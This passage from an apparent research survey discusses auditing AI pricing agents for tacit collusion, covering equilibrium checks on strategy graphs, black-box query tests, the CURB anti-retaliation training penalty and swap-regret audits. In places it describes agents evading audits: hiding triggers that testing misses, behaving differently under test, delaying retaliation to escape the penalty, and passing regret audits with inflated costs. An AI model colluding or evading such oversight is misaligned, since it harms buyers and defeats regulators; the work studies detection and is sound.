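Now suppose that each firm copies the other's last price. The best loop from the start still gives 3, so the strategies pass the Nash test. But after one undercut, both firms price low for ever and earn 1, although either could get back to 3 by setting a high price once. The strategies therefore fail the SPE test. The smallest ε for which they form an ε-SPE is the largest gain a firm can make by deviating at any position. Here it is 2, which is far too large for the pair to count as nearly in equilibrium.

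An authority may have a description of a program's rules instead of its code. Brice and colleagues therefore allow machines with several permitted moves in the same situation. The check then determines whether every set of strategies that fits the description is an equilibrium, and it still takes polynomial time. Checking also takes polynomial time for discounted payoffs, but probably not for firms whose only goal is to keep their cash balance from ever falling below zero. For these firms, the size of the balance matters as well as the position, and checking an SPE is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP.

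The problem also becomes harder if the authority knows only one firm's program. It can ask whether buyers are sure to do well whenever the other firms respond rationally to that program. Brice and colleagues build the known program into the graph and ask whether buyers do well in every equilibrium among the remaining firms. For mean payoffs this question is coNP-complete, because the other firms' strategies are again unknown.

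### How the number of positions grows

A polynomial-time algorithm is useful only if the list of positions is short enough to write down. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that if n firms each choose from m prices and remember the last l periods, there are m^(nl) possible memories. The table uses 15 prices, as do most of the Q-learning experiments.

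| Firms | Periods remembered | Possible memories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 225 |
| 2 | 2 | 50,625 |
| 2 | 3 | about 11 million |
| 5 | 1 | 759,375 |
| 2 | 100 | more than 10^235 |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could compute exact best responses for more than 2,000 frozen Q-learning agents because those agents fit the case in the first row. They used dynamic programming because their agents discount future profit. For agents that maximise their average reward, Karp's algorithm would compute the best responses from the same tables. Both methods work with simultaneous moves, because a frozen, deterministic rival's next price follows from the previous prices. If the frozen rival randomises with known probabilities, a linear programme gives the best response.

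The last row roughly describes a language-model agent that sees 100 past periods. A neural network that reads exact prices has no finite list of situations, unless one counts every number the computer can store. Eschenbaum and Meylahn observe that sets of situations this large are unmanageable for the learning algorithms too, so real agents will probably compress what they remember. An auditor who knew the compressed form could list the situations in that form instead, but networks rarely store it in a way anyone can read.

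For neural policies, the practical substitute is to freeze one agent and train another to exploit it. If the second agent finds a profitable deviation, the original pair is not in equilibrium, and the gain from that deviation is a lower bound on the best-response gain. Finding none does not establish that the pair is in equilibrium, because the training may have missed one.

### Testing an agent without reading it

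An auditor who can run a frozen agent but cannot read it can choose the agent's inputs and record its prices. How much this reveals depends on whether the auditor can also set the agent's memory. A Q-learning agent with 15 prices responds only to the last two prices, so 225 queries reveal its whole policy, and the auditor can then apply the exact check.

If the auditor can only feed the agent one price after another, it can miss important behaviour in even a small program. For example, a program could price high until it sees a particular sequence of ten prices, and then price low for ever. It would need only eleven states, one for each stage of the sequence and one for the price war. With 15 possible prices, there are about 577 billion such sequences, and trying them all one after another at 1,000 prices a second would take more than 180 years. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline,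 Long and Zhang, 2024) cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. It also mentions Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a system can behave differently under test.

Random tests support weaker conclusions. If an agent does not retaliate in any of 1,000 randomly chosen situations, the auditor can be 95% confident that it retaliates in fewer than 0.3% of all situations. But the situations that matter are those in which a rival has just undercut the agent, and these may be a tiny fraction of the total.

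Experimenters have tested frozen Q-learning agents by forcing an undercut, pairing the agents with new partners and playing them against scripted opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect the same tests to work on neural agents.

A single forced undercut reveals little about agents that maximise their average reward, so the auditor should let the deviation continue. This need not take long if the policies are finite and deterministic. If a one-period-memory agent with 15 prices faces a script that always charges the same low price, their prices must start to repeat within 225 periods. The average reward over the repeating part equals the long-run average reward from that deviation.

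A credible threat must also be worth carrying out, which experimenters have tested less. An auditor could start a price war, then override the punishing agent so that it returns to the high price early. If the agent's long-run average reward rises, the threat is not credible. Two firms that copy each other fail this test, since either can end their endless price war with one high price. Firms that answer an undercut with one low turn pass, because their average reward is 3 whether or not they shorten the punishment. As with any query test, a few overrides can expose an empty threat but cannot prove that a threat is credible.

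### Reading the shape of a policy

The override test and the best-response calculation need profit figures, which an authority may not have. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a test that doesn't need them. The auditor records the price each frozen agent sets in every situation and draws an arrow from each situation to the one that follows. With deterministic policies, every path eventually enters a loop. If the agents compete, most situations lead straight to the competitive prices. If they punish and then forgive, most situations should lead first to a price war and then back to high prices, so many paths pass through the same few situations.

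Their main measure is the largest number of situations whose path to the final loop runs through a single point outside it. To calibrate it, they used a market with three prices and nine situations, for which they had a complete list of 101 Nash equilibria. The measure was 1 in every equilibrium they classed as competitive and between 5 and the maximum of 8 in every fully collusive one. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The correlation between the measure and the profit gain was 0.67 overall, 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95, and close to zero at 0.1, where hardly any pair colluded.

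These correlations show that the measure helps to predict high profits, but not that it detects credible threats, because a path through a price war can exist whether or not the war deters anyone. The trained pairs come from nearly the same market as those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, where at least one agent in almost every pair had a profitable deviation. An authority that knows the firms' costs and demand should use the same queries to compute best responses directly.

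The measure also misses high prices protected by the threat of a permanent price war. It covers only the part of the graph that contains the most situations, and that part looks competitive if every undercut leads to low prices for ever. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classed as competitive, 27 contain a high price protected in this way. They found that Q-learning rarely produces such policies. An auditor who knows the firms' current prices can still detect these policies by following the arrows from those prices and then from a single undercut.

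Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their method as a way to choose cases for closer study. They give no cutoff above which a pair counts as collusive. The authority would still have to verify that the policy it queried is the one setting prices in the market, and an agent that keeps learning may have changed by the time the audit ends.

### Training agents not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja use a similar idea during training. Their method, CURB, compares how an agent prices after its rival has cooperated with how it prices after its rival has defected. Let C(a) and D(a) be the probabilities that the agent charges price a in these two cases. The total variation distance between them is

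$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_a |D(a)-C(a)| .$$

The distance is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. During training, the agent's reward is its profit minus λ times this distance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The theorem concerns penal codes of the kind Abreu described. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest one-period reward, and L the discounted loss that punishment inflicts on a firm that deviates. Sivachandran and Paleja show that a punishment which deters must produce a distance of at least

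$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{(1-\delta)\,L}{R}.$$

If the method wrongly classifies a share α of the rival's moves as cooperation or defection, with α below ε\*/2, and if

$$\lambda\ >\ \frac{R}{\varepsilon^*-2\alpha},$$

then no penal code with a real punishment can be a resting point of the learning process. Any penal code that survives prescribes the same prices whether or not somebody has deviated.

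The proof assumes two players who discount the future, finitely many prices, and policies that depend on a finite summary of the past. The agreed path must be deterministic. The theorem doesn't show that learning reaches a resting point, or that the prices there are competitive.

The penalty the theorem requires can be very large. In the market of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a price war cost the undercutting agent 0.208 in discounted profit on average, while one-period profits vary by about 0.335. With a discount factor of 0.95, ε\* is about 0.03. The CURB experiments measure profit in multiples of the monopoly profit, and in those units the penalty λ would have to exceed about 32 even if the method never misclassified a move. The largest penalty in the experiments was 0.5. The theorem therefore does not explain the experiments' success, which is evidence only of how the method performs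 in practice.

The guarantee is weaker still for very patient agents. As δ approaches 1, the loss from a brief price war stays bounded, so ε\* shrinks to zero and the required penalty grows without limit. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, the theorem is useful only against permanent punishments, but temporary punishments are enough to support most of the cooperation that the folk theorem allows.

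Removing punishment may also leave two agents that both charge the monopoly price whatever happens, because neither has learned that undercutting would raise its profit. CURB therefore has a second part, which Sivachandran and Paleja call belief injection. Every 100 steps, each agent receives five invented experiences in which it undercuts, its rival keeps cooperating, and it collects the resulting profit. No theorem covers this part, and it requires the designer to know the demand function well enough to calculate that profit.

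In simulations of Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, using both parts with λ = 0.2 reduced the average profit gain over 20 runs from 88% to 0.3%. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the gain close to zero. CURB also eliminated collusion between agents that choose quantities and substantially reduced it between agents that use neural networks.

Belief injection alone changed little, and the penalty alone lowered profits only partly. Yet when Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents with only the penalty, at λ = 0.5, and then forced one to undercut, its rival did not respond at all. These results suggest that threats supported only some of the excess profit, and that the rest persisted because the agents did not know what undercutting would earn.

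CURB may also suppress harmless responses, depending on what counts as defection. The total variation distance ignores the size of a price change, so an agent that always drops from 1.60 to 1.59 after an undercut has a distance of 1, the same as one that starts a price war. In a market with differentiated products, a firm that considers only its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, so the penalty discourages ordinary competition along with retaliation. A fall in both firms' costs could cause the same problem if one firm lowers its price a period before the other.

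Sivachandran and Paleja reply that the designer can define defection so as to target only coordination that harms others. This gives the designer some control over which of the rival's moves trigger the comparison, but it doesn't distinguish a competitive response to an undercut from a punishment. The problem hardly arises in their simulations, because costs and demand never change and a constant price is the competitive outcome. In a real market, agents may need to respond to their rivals to compete.

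Agents can also evade the measure. The experiments compare an agent's price only with its rival's price one period earlier, so an agent with a longer memory could delay its retaliation and avoid much of the penalty.

### What price records can show

Price records generally cannot show which threats, if any, keep prices high. Firms never have to carry out a threat that works perfectly, so it leaves no trace in the records. A price war would appear there, but it may have followed a fall in demand instead of a firm undercutting its rivals.

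Hartline and colleagues instead test something that records can show, which is whether a seller's prices were good replies to the market conditions it actually faced. Let u_t(p) be the profit that the seller would have earned in round t by charging p, with its rivals' prices in that round unchanged. The seller draws its price from a distribution π_t. Its calibrated regret, which is the same thing as swap regret, is

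$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_t}\big[u_t(\sigma(p))-u_t(p)\big],$$

where σ replaces each price with another, so that every 10 might become an 8 and every 5 a 6. A seller passes if its regret is close to zero for some plausible level of cost.

When firms move simultaneously and receive the rewards of the price game, a firm always earns exactly 1 more in the current round by pricing low than by pricing high. Its regret per round is therefore the share of rounds in which it prices high. Two firms that always price high each have a regret of 1 per round and fail the audit. They fail whether they fear punishment or have never tried undercutting, because the audit does not account for how a rival would have reacted.

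This makes the audit useful against high prices that don't rest on threats. In the earlier example, one seller tosses a coin to choose between 5 and 10 euros, and a no-regret learner settles on 9. The learner has almost no regret and passes the audit. The other seller earns 2.50 a round and could have earned 8 by always charging 8, so its regret is 5.50. It would fail the audit even if it reported a falsely high cost, because no cost brings its regret below 1.50. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues stress that prices are sure to be competitive only if both sellers have low swap regret, so an authority has to audit every seller in the market.

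A weaker standard would compare the seller only with the best single price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions this as a possible audit, although it recommends swap regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, give a strong reason to prefer swap regret. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a constant share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and neither could have earned noticeably more by charging any single price throughout.

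### The data a regret audit needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller posted, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which it chose among prices. The auditor does not need the rivals' data. To estimate sales at prices the seller did not post in a given round, the auditor gives more weight to rounds in which the seller posted an unlikely price. If a seller charges 8 in 5% of rounds, each of those rounds counts 20 times in the estimate for 8.

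The original audit works only if the seller tries every price from time to time. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes the assumption least favourable to the seller about any price it avoids. Since demand does not rise with price, sales at an untried price of 8 can be no higher than at 7, so the audit assumes they would have been equal. A seller therefore cannot benefit from leaving prices untried, though an honest one may have to experiment more to pass.

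Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, passing sellers with regret up to r and failing those with at least 2r at every plausible cost, if

$$T\ \ge\ 2\log\!\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^{2}.$$

Here k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, and π_min is the smallest probability with which the seller uses any price it does not avoid. In this theorem, regret is calculated using the unfavourable assumption about untried prices.

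With 15 prices, a highest price of 1, a minimum probability of 1%, r = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 17 billion rounds, or almost half a million years if prices change every 15 minutes. The bound covers the worst case. Hartline and colleagues used only a million rounds in their own simulation, but even that would take more than 28 years at the same pace. Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions. Reducing the amount of data it needs remains an open problem.

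### High prices that pass

A seller can pass the test while charging collusive prices if the authority does not know its costs. In the simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning agents had unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. In the most profitable competitive equilibrium they would have charged 0.50 and 0.55, but they usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was about 0.003, so it would pass if the authority considered that cost plausible.

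The algorithm in this example used the seller's true cost, but its prices looked like those of a competitive firm with higher costs. The remedy is to narrow the range of plausible costs, either by investigating the industry or by requiring pricing software to log the costs its users enter.

A seller that isn't colluding can also fail the test if its algorithm is bad at maximising profit. Hartline and colleagues accept such errors because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has little reason to use a bad one.

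The audit also assesses a seller's behaviour over a past period, not the program that produced it. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program passes if the coin selects the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues argue that data alone cannot support a stronger conclusion. Because the audit assesses only past behaviour, an agent that would punish undercutting but currently charges competitive prices also passes.

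Some profitable coordination may escape any test that looks at one firm at a time. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study auctions in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. Suppose each of two bidders draws its bid uniformly between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if they draw independently, but only 1/2 if they always bid the same amount. Matching bids therefore cost the seller a quarter of its revenue. Each bidder's own bids still have the same distribution as before, so a test of one bidder's history cannot detect the coordination better than chance.

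The coordination in this example needs no threat. Xu and colleagues also argue that it can pass a regret audit, because competing bidders with the same unexplained variation in their bids would have at least as much regret. They prove only part of this claim and support the rest with simulations. In simulated data, comparing the bidders with each other reveals the coordination. But in real bidding data from the Ethereum blockchain, many honest pairs were so strongly correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. These results concern auctions and do not show that sellers could hide high posted prices in the same way.

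### Whether the law asks about threats

US courts require an express agreement before they hold firms liable for fixing prices, according to Hartline and colleagues (2024). In its 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". One reason for this approach is that courts find it hard to design a remedy. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

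Courts may infer an agreement from parallel prices if further evidence tends to exclude independent action. Proof of a credible threat would not obviously help, since a threat is credible precisely when each firm has its own reasons to carry it out. Evidence that firms exchanged information is more useful. In its 2024 case against RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, the US Justice Department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents, as Hartline and colleagues recount.

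The mechanism would matter more under some proposed rules. The economist Joseph Harrington has suggested prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, and retaliation against price cuts could be one of them. An authority could enforce such a rule with the exact check for small programs and query tests for larger ones. But as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out, a ban on threats would not cover agents that keep prices high without them. Requiring low swap regret would cover many of these agents, and the authority would not have to establish why their prices are high.
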